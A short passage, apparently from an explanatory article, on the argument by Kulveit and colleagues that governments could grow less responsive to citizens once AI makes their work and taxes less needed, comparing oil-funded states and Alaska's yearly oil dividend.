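Governments have to protect those property rights and collect those taxes, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they may also become less responsive to citizens once they no longer depend on citizens' work and taxes. Oil is a rough comparison because it can bring in a lot of money with few workers. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but some other oil-rich governments have shared much less. Alaska's government already answered to voters when it created the fund, so people might more easily secure a share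 of AI's profits while employers and governments still need their work.
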